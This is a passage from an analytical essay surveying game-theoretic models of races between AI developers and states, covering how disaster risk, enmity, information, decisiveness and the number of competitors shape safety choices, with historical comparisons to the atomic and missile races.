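A second racer usually adds some danger, but often less than the first. Suppose the loser's system can also cause a disaster, and each system does so independently with probability p. A second system then raises the total risk by p(1 − p), which is less than p. Under these assumptions, the LessWrong example with D = 9W is a coordination game only when p is between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. In the comments, the post's author makes a similar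 point without the figures, saying that restraint can be dominant over the whole upper range of risk if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

A small change to the RAND model has the same effect. Abraham and colleagues apply the shared cost if either country accelerates, even if the careful one wins. If the cost applied only when an accelerating country won, the first country to accelerate would add (1 − x)c to the expected cost and the second would add xc. In the numerical example without a private cost, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for c below about 2.7, a coordination game from there up to 8, and a game where restraint is dominant above 8. Chicken is again impossible, because x is less than one half.

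The second racer adds more harm than the first only if the rivalry itself is dangerous. A developer with no serious competitor can stop when a test goes badly, but two evenly matched developers may each feel unable to stop. If most of the danger comes from this pressure, the race could be a game of Chicken. But a second racer might reduce the danger of war, because a state that expects to lose has more reason to attack its rival's project than one that thinks it can still win. The extra harm c₂ would then be smaller, perhaps negative, and the second state would have more reason to race.

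### Whether states have to race

Aschenbrenner, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that understood AGI well enough to worry about safety would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. His argument involves both an incentive to race ahead, which in game terms means that T exceeds R, and a fear that others will do so, which means a low estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. A large enough disaster risk removes the incentive but does less to reduce the fear.

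Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and use them to argue against him. Suppose that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. A nuclear power would then see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, because the rival could take away its ability to retaliate. It might risk a limited war by attacking the project's data centers or chip factories before the system was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

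The same premises make loss of control more frightening. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that it would confer a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that such growth would also, in theory, make control hardest. Even a controlled system might give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman call the resulting coordination game a "trust dilemma", which states could escape by verifying that nobody has started a project to build such a system. They think verification is feasible because the project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy.

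This argument is a good reply to anyone who stresses the size of the prize and ignores the danger. In the RAND notation, the features of superintelligence that raise A also raise c. But the argument does not show that c rises faster than g, and the game changes only if c overtakes g. A government could accept every step and still prefer running these risks itself to letting a rival run them. The argument also depends on leaders recognizing the danger as clearly as the prize.

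In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a Prisoner's Dilemma that represents the case for racing, with payoffs of T = 4 for racing alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 2 for mutual racing and S = 0 for restraint alone. They lower P to 1 because a race would increase several risks, including preventive war and the misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and making AI systems behave as their designers intend would not remove all of these. They then lower T to 3 because military dominance may require a long lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the project. Since T now equals R, they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

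That conclusion is fragile because racing and restraint now do equally well against a rival that restrains, while racing still does better against a rival that races. Any doubt about whether the rival will restrain therefore favours racing. The two philosophers ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs and not the exact numbers, but the order alone is enough to cause this problem.

They also apply the extra risk only when both sides race. If a lone racer faces some of it too, T falls below R and the game becomes a proper coordination game. If the risk from a two-sided race is much larger, so that P falls below S, racing is no longer the best response to racing. They allow for this in a footnote, saying that extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. With their original T of 4, this larger risk would make the game Chicken.

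Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does. They think this case is unrealistic because racing makes a rival more likely to race, and because a state can use deterrence or negotiation instead. In 2025 they did not believe a race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the release of models for anyone to download. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, disagreed. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of a national race, but it is a reason an American government might hesitate to assume that China would hold back.

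Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses three games to show that whether AI development is an arms race depends on the risk of disaster. In her arms race, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses 1 by building, and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In her "suicide race", building by either player destroys everything, so both lose 10 and any player that builds loses another 1. Neither should build. In the third game, the chance of destruction is 50 percent. A player gets 0 if neither builds (R), −1 if it builds alone (T), −6 if both build (P) and −10 if only the other builds (S), so each wants to do what the other does. With her other numbers unchanged, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below a 45 percent chance of destruction and a coordination game between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, not building is the dominant strategy. Grace says she made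 up the numbers, and she argues only that people shouldn't assume AI development is an arms race.

She also questions whether a player should always race when its rival does. In one of her more detailed models, a player divides its effort between safety and capability, and half of its safety work also makes the rival's system safer. She assumes that a system built without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of destroying the world and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Although the rival spends nothing on safety, the player does best to put all its effort into safety. This reduces its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but the player is better off if the rival wins with some safety than if the player wins with none. The result is sensitive to her assumptions, especially that the rival would use the safety work. If the rival would not use it, the player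 gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes the fact that people are racing from the claim that racing serves their interests. Developers can be mistaken to race, so their racing does not prove that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, though it does give each of them a reason to expect the others to race.

### Racing a rival that has stopped

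The atomic projects of the Second World War show how a false belief about a rival can sustain a race. The essay *Are you really in a race?*, drawing on histories by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilárd and others urged the United States to build a bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. President Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941, and annual spending peaked at 0.4 percent of US economic output. But in June 1942, Germany decided against a comparable effort. Its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

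*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a further reason, which resembles the disaster risk in the models above. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in the German program, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The Americans had the same worry but calculated that the chance was small. Two sides in a race can thus judge a shared danger differently, and neither may know what the other has concluded.

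For scientists who joined only to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, the race was a coordination game, and reliable news of the German decision would have removed their reason for racing. The US government may have seen the race differently, since it continued the project after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and used the bomb against Japan three months later. By then it had reasons to build the weapon that did not depend on a German rival.

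## Models in which developers choose how much safety to give up

Developers usually choose a degree of safety rather than simply racing or holding back. They decide how many weeks of testing to allow, how many engineers to keep on security, and how tightly to restrict the finished system. Several models therefore treat safety as a level that each developer sets once, without waiting to see what its rivals do. Their results differ on two questions that matter for policy: whether developers should know how far along their rivals are, and whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

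### How much safety a leader can afford

Most of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

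Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range of capabilities, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by giving up a little over a tenth of the safety scale. If μ is 5, a team that abandons safety completely gains only one point, while teams' capabilities may differ by up to five.

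Consider two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead Δ of 0.3 and an enmity e of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent.

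If the leader were any more careful than this, it would lose the race to a less safe follower. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the follower's choice of safety in the same situation as (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes its score equal to the leader's. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the follower's safety is 0.3, half the leader's.

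### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings, in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. In the first, a team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. These two effects balance at s = μ/(en). In the second setting, a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams choose more safety.

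The following disaster risks are averages over all the teams' possible capabilities for μ = 1, with the same numbers of teams and levels of enmity as in the paper's graphs.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

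Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas support only part of this claim. Total ignorance is always safest, but with an enmity of 0.5 the teams in the table are safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper for cases where both enmity and μ are low. When μ rises to 2, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk does increase with knowledge, from 0 percent under total ignorance to 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are known to both teams.

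The switch happens because different situations are dangerous in the two settings. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes large risks if the second team is close. As μ grows, the probability that all the teams are weak falls much faster than the probability that the top two are close.

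Total ignorance is also hard to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues thought it nearly described AI research in 2013, when organizations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It does not describe companies that publish test scores with each new model well.

### Decisiveness

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by L wins with probability

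1 / [1 + exp(−mL)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent of the time if m is 10 and almost always if m is 100. Armstrong's model is the limit in which m is infinite.

Disaster risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting safety is only worthwhile if a small gain in performance makes victory much more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises this way when states know no one's capability or only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at maximum decisiveness than at minimum. In their simulations, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, m, then falls slightly once m is above 20.

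Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, while two that discover they are close may both cut safety sharply to get ahead. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous just above that. The extra danger does not keep growing, and at the decisive extreme Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether knowledge is public or private. At every level of decisiveness, the race is at least as safe when states do not know even their own capabilities as it is under private knowledge.

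Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and to rise as this becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the project became faster and more secretive. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which is a simpler explanation.

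The missile and space races illustrate the role of information. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union offered no proof, and instead of giving up, the United States concluded that it was behind and built faster. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. In the space race, the Soviet lead was small and visible to everyone. The United States had given its own program low priority, but it launched its first satellite in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

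Historical cases chosen to illustrate a model cannot test it, and the missile case shows a practical difficulty with disclosure. Credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the buildup, but a state with four missiles has good reason to hide that fact. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the information setting as fixed and leave the choice to disclose or spy for later work. (Models of races that unfold over time take up hidden capability separately.)

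They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can make states cut safety for no benefit. Their 2023 example contrasted excitement about large language models with experts' belief that transformative AI was decades away. The example is now a poor one, but the point is still sound because in their model a developer's safety depends on how decisive it *believes* the race to be.

### When the most reckless developer sets the pace

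*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a different kind of race, in which all N developers end up with a usable system and compete for a prize with it. Any of these systems can cause a catastrophe. Each developer i chooses how loosely to restrict its system, xᵢ, up to a maximum of x̄. A looser system is stronger but more dangerous. A catastrophe follows if any system exceeds a critical level of x, which nobody knows. If the loosest system is at level x, the chance of a catastrophe is F(x). This is weakest-link risk, as in the RAND model.

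If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins the prize with a probability equal to xᵢᵅ divided by the sum of every developer's xᵅ. The exponent α measures decisiveness. A catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, losing the contest is worth 0 and winning is worth πᵢ. Developer i therefore tries to maximize

(1 − F) × (its chance of winning) × πᵢ − F,

with F evaluated at the loosest level that anyone has chosen.

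A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival can gain strength by loosening its restrictions to match that rival, without making a catastrophe more likely. So in any pure-strategy equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, even if they value the prize differently.

By the same reasoning, maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, because if all the others have removed every restriction, a developer that keeps some only lowers its own chance of winning. More careful equilibria may also exist, so the game has the structure of a Stag Hunt with many levels of restraint instead of two. Polborn cites an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players would naturally settle on the best of these equilibria, and notes that only the best would survive if they moved one after another. Both points suggest that developers are unlikely to end up in a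 more reckless equilibrium by accident, but even the best equilibrium can be very dangerous.

How dangerous it is depends on the developer with the largest π, because that developer has the most to gain by loosening its restrictions a little further than the rest. If it is content with the common level, so is everyone else. If it isn't, it moves and the others follow. For a level x below the maximum to be an equilibrium, it must satisfy

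[(N − 1)/N²] × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x),

where π is the most reckless developer's value for the prize. The left side grows with the temptation to get ahead. The term (N − 1)/N² measures how much a small advantage improves one developer's chance against N − 1 equal rivals. The right side, ε(x), is what Polborn calls the *survival elasticity*, or the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when restrictions become 1 percent looser. If that 1 percent lowers the chance of survival from 60 to 58.8 percent, the elasticity is 2. Restraint lasts only if the next step is dangerous enough to frighten the boldest developer.

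In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of a catastrophe rises linearly with x. With two developers and α = 3, if both value winning at 0.02, meaning that a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as winning is good, the best equilibrium has a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If one of them instead values winning at 0.1, the chance rises to 6.7 percent, and it would be no higher if both did. Persuading the more careful developer to be even more careful would therefore not reduce this risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a milder version of this result, in which a state chooses less safety when its rival cares less about a disaster, but still chooses more than the rival does.

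High decisiveness can lead even developers with a strong aversion to catastrophe to accept a large risk of it. With two developers that both value winning at 0.1, raising decisiveness (α) from 3 to 30 increases the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium from 6.7 to 42 percent, and at an α of 300 the chance is 88 percent. Polborn shows that for any positive value of the prize, there is a level of decisiveness above which every developer drops all restrictions. This result requires that loosening restrictions cost almost no money. If a stronger system were expensive enough to build, the expense would hold developers back, as in the entry games.

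### Two rivals or ten

Polborn finds that two is the most dangerous number of developers. A single developer has no rivals to beat, so it develops AI safely. A small advantage has the greatest effect on who wins when there are two developers. With ten, the advantage is worth less because nine rivals still have a good chance of winning, but a developer that causes a catastrophe by pursuing it suffers as much as it would with one rival.

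His inequality considers only small steps, so it can understate the temptation in a crowded and decisive contest. A developer with nine equal rivals gains little from a slightly looser system, but a jump of 10 percent may make it the favorite. The next table gives the lowest chance of catastrophe that can be an equilibrium in his example when π = 0.1. The columns headed "any step" are new calculations that also check whether a larger jump would benefit the developer.

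| Developers | α = 3, small steps | α = 3, any step | α = 30, small steps | α = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Risk is still highest with two competitors, but in a decisive race, adding more reduces it much less than the inequality implies. Going from two competitors to ten lowers the risk by about a fifth, not by half.

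Armstrong's model usually gives the opposite result. In the earlier table, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. The results differ because only the winner can cause a disaster in Armstrong's model, where all the other teams stop once one has won. A team that cuts safety therefore adds to the danger only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams. When no team knows any team's capability, the gain from a small cut is the same regardless of the number of teams, but the expected loss from it falls in proportion to 1/n. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its system beyond the common level adds to the danger whether it wins or loses, and its gain from doing so shrinks as the number of developers grows.

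When capabilities are public, Armstrong's teams have a further reason to cut safety as more teams join, because the gap between the best two tends to narrow. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. A larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely, and if μ is high enough, this outweighs the loss of safety at each level of capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent if capabilities are private, but raises it from about 10 to 22 percent if they are public.

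Polborn's result also requires π to be at most 1. A catastrophe deprives a developer of its chance at the prize, and that chance shrinks as rivals join. If the prize matters a great deal, survival is worth much less in a crowded field, so developers take more risks. A developer with π = 1 would give up certain survival without the prize for a 50-50 gamble between winning and a catastrophe. Polborn thinks the restriction is mild because he expects almost everyone to refuse such a bet.

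The restriction looks less mild when converted to Armstrong's measure of enmity. If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, losing is worth 1/(1 + π) in Polborn's model, so his developers have an enmity of π/(1 + π). His limit of π = 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and his numerical example, with π = 0.1, to only 0.09. Emery-Xu's main example has an enmity of 0.9, which corresponds to π = 9. At that value, with α = 3, adding a third developer to Polborn's own model raises the lowest possible risk from 55 percent to at least 60 percent. His result may therefore apply to companies that could accept a competitor's success, but not to hostile states that consider defeat nearly as bad as extinction.

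Polborn's assumption that risk depends on the weakest link, rather than on everyone's average care, also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's safety level counts as well as the winner's. States then invest less in safety, because some of the performance each gives up goes towards making its rival's victory safer. With no information, a fully decisive race, an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1, disaster risk is 44 percent if only the winner's safety counts and 69 percent if both count equally. Letting losers cause disasters therefore does not by itself make developers careful. It helps in Polborn's model because the developer that takes the first step beyond the common level bears the full added danger.

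### Racing to win something nobody should want

Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings doom. If a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, total spending on speed rises and less remains for safety. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does.

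In this model, firms race to be first, and safety takes resources. In Polborn's earlier model, firms compete with finished products, and safety only makes a system weaker. A firm that moves an engineer from safety to speed brings AGI closer and also raises its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. A firm that controlled all the resources would have no rivals to gain from, so it would have less reason to give up safety.

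Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but with more, the risk of doom is so high that achieving it has a negative expected value. The firms still race. Dziuda, who teaches at the public policy school UChicago Harris, explains in the school's account of the paper (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win.

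A simple calculation, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9 to everyone, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival achieves it, the firm gets −1.8. A firm with an even chance of beating that rival expects −1.4 from racing, which is better than the −1.8 from staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that waiting before an irreversible investment normally becomes more valuable as the harm from a mistake grows, but in a race the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision and the fear of being second drives it instead.

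The cancellation is exact only if the firm's participation doesn't change the danger. In the calculation above, the firm would stay out if joining raised the chance of disaster from 20 percent to more than about 24 percent. The argument is therefore a weaker excuse for a company whose entry speeds up everyone else. A small firm joining a crowded race may add almost nothing to the danger, but a leading developer could easily add four percentage points.

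Giving every firm more computing power or money always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use some of the extra resources to make their systems safer. In a crowded market, the same support makes the outcome more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with few firms, so a government would need to know whether its own industry is above or below the critical size.

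Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Dziuda also considers a cautious public project, which might encourage private firms to slow down, and ways for a firm to commit to more safety. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, whereas in Chicken a promise of restraint encourages the rival to race.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model also helps explain why executives who are investing billions in AI ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to cut safety, so a firm can want the rule for selfish reasons. A firm might also favor regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors.

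### Which result applies

The three models agree that one developer is safer than two. None of them counts the danger of leaving such a powerful technology in one organization's hands, so this is not a sufficient argument for a monopoly. On the step from two developers to three or more, the answer depends on facts that the models take as given:

- whether a careless developer that loses the race can still cause a catastrophe;
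- how bad a developer thinks it would be to lose, compared with a catastrophe;
- whether a new developer brings its own resources or draws on those of existing ones.

The assumption that losers cannot cause a catastrophe seems doubtful for today's companies. Several firms run powerful systems, and a firm in second place does not shut its systems down when another firm releases a better one. That favors Polborn's earlier model. But his conclusion also requires that executives would much rather lose than risk a catastrophe, and competition for scarce chips and researchers looks more like the fixed pool in the 2026 paper. On balance, these models give a government little reason to expect that adding competitors to a two-way race would make it safer, and even less reason if the race is between hostile states.

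Competition can also lead developers to wait too long before deploying AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI under safety risk, and finds that a first-mover advantage can lead them to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are closely related. But firms may also hold back too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risks themselves. The number of firms in a market is a weak predictor of which problem is more likely.

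### Making the prize smaller

Since enmity drives the danger in Armstrong's model, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI firms promise in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and every firm values a unit of donated money at 1 − w, where w measures how far the chosen causes are from its own preferences. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

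e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Suppose firms promise half the prize and w is 0.2. For the earlier leader, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, effective enmity falls to about 0.56 and safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.49, even though it gives away half of what it wins, because it is much more likely to survive and win. The follower's payoff rises from 0 to 0.22. With a promise of 75 percent, the leader can choose full safety.

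A donation to a cause that everyone values benefits even firms that never compete, so unlike Naudé and Dimitri's second prize, it does not reward joining the race.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most to gain from a windfall clause when competition is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no firm could leave the promise to others. A single firm that cares little about catastrophe could therefore block it.

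Enforcement is a harder problem, because a company that gained enormous wealth and power from AI might be able to ignore the courts, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognized. If its rivals expect this, the promise will not reassure them beforehand. The clause also works only if the winner can divide the prize and give part of it away. Bova and colleagues suggest that the prize could be market share or economic power as well as profit. It is much harder to see how a state could give away part of a military advantage, so the clause is more useful to companies than to governments.

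## Models in which developers can change speed as the race goes on

A developer that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and one that has paused can start again. The models in the previous section leave this out. When a race plays out over time, developers have two more reasons to slow down. A rival may slow down in response, and research done in the meantime may make the technology safer. But a rival can also use the delay to catch up, or to get ahead in secret.

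### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published two months after *Racing to Ruin*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Development costs them nothing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can affect.

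A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) depends on how far that firm is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the hazard, so this is a form of weakest-link risk.

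Firm i's profit is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If both *pace*, which means developing at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. With a discount rate of r, each firm is then worth

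1 / [r − g(α − β)]

for every dollar of its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but they face a hazard. If that hazard is a constant λ, each firm is worth

1 / [r + λ − (α − β)].

Joint pacing is therefore worth more than joint racing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra growth from racing. If α − β is 0.04 and g is 0.5, profits grow by 4 percent a year when both firms race and 2 percent when both pace. Both firms therefore prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 2 percent a year.

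A hazard of 2 percent a year adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years and 63 percent within fifty. Firms in this model would accept a slightly lower hazard because they count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to pace themselves.

### What one firm can achieve alone

Both firms may race even if they both prefer pacing. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When both firms slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because it also gains from its rival's slower progress. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

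These two values are the equilibrium cutoffs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when the hazard is constant. When the hazard varies, the paper replaces it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value. Always racing is an equilibrium only below the upper cutoff, and permanent pacing is an equilibrium only above the lower cutoff, so both are equilibria between the two.

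The next table applies these results with α = 0.10, β = 0.06, g = 0.5 and r = 0.10, which put the cutoffs at 2 and 5 percent a year. Its values are multiples of current annual profit.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria | Longest pause worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only | None |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing | 2.6 years |
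| 4% | 10.0 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing | 4.5 years |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing only | 6.9 years |

In the middle region the firms are in a coordination game. At a hazard of 3 percent, each would gain about an eighth if both switched from racing to pacing, but neither can make the other switch by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout, but even that loss is enough to keep the race going.

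The pacing strategy also covers firms that are not level with each other or have already passed the threshold. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, then waits for its rival and safety to catch up. Once level, the firms race if they are below the threshold, pace if they are at it, and pause if they are above it.

Firms pause only if safety is close enough behind, because they give up growth during a pause while the hazard remains. The last column of the table gives the longest pause that two level firms would accept. At a hazard of 3 percent, they would wait up to 2.6 years for safety to catch up. With these numbers, firms that race from the threshold also take 2.6 years to get that far ahead of safety. After that, even firms that would have paced from the start prefer to keep racing, so an agreement reached later may be worthless to them.

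So far, the firms' choices depend only on their capabilities and the state of safety. If they can also react to past behavior, they can sustain pacing with the same threat as in the RAND repeated game, where both race permanently if either stops pacing. This threat works for hazards up to the upper cutoff, provided joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, so it does not widen the range of hazards in which firms can pace permanently.

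But reacting to the past does allow other kinds of cooperation, some of which are dangerous because they may increase firms' profits and not their safety. In the middle region, if r + λ is less than α, two firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. In the example with a hazard of 3 percent, lowering the discount rate from 10 percent to 5 percent would meet this condition.

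Below the lower cutoff, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that firms that start level on the threshold must race, but only if they discount the future heavily enough. With these values of α and β, the discount rate would have to be about a third. More patient firms might restrain themselves partially, but they could not pace forever, because each can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing.

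### Faster progress in safety

Faster safety research favors pacing overall. It reduces how far racing firms get ahead of the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous and by itself would encourage it. But it also raises the speed at which firms can develop safely, which favors pacing, and in this model that effect is at least as strong. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 2 and 5 percent a year to 0.8 and 2 percent. A hazard of 3 percent would then rule out always racing.

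With a constant hazard, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress removes the racing equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily as capability gets further above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing gains them very little but also takes them above the threshold very slowly, so both the gain and the danger shrink.

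Suppose the hazard rises by κ for each unit of capability above the threshold, where a unit is a year's development at full speed. As g approaches 1, the cutoffs for κ approach (α − β)(r − α + β) and α(r − α + β), limits derived here from the paper's formulas. In the example, these are 0.24 and 0.6 percentage points. Racing is an equilibrium at every g if κ is below 0.6 points, and permanent pacing is never an equilibrium if κ is below 0.24 points. Safety research can therefore make pacing more attractive without ending a race that has already begun.

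The model assumes, probably too optimistically, that both firms can see the safety threshold and agree on where it is. If one firm thinks safety is further along than its rival does, it would regard its own development as pacing, while the rival would see it as racing and might start racing too. By fixing g, the model also leaves out how much each firm chooses to spend on safety research that benefits both, which matters in practice.

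### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this delay as a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, which is when rivals first see it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. If the rival then races too, the cheater keeps that lead until a disaster occurs.

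With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

1/a − e^(−aL) (1/a − 1/b), where a = r + λ − α + gβ and b = r + λ − α + β.

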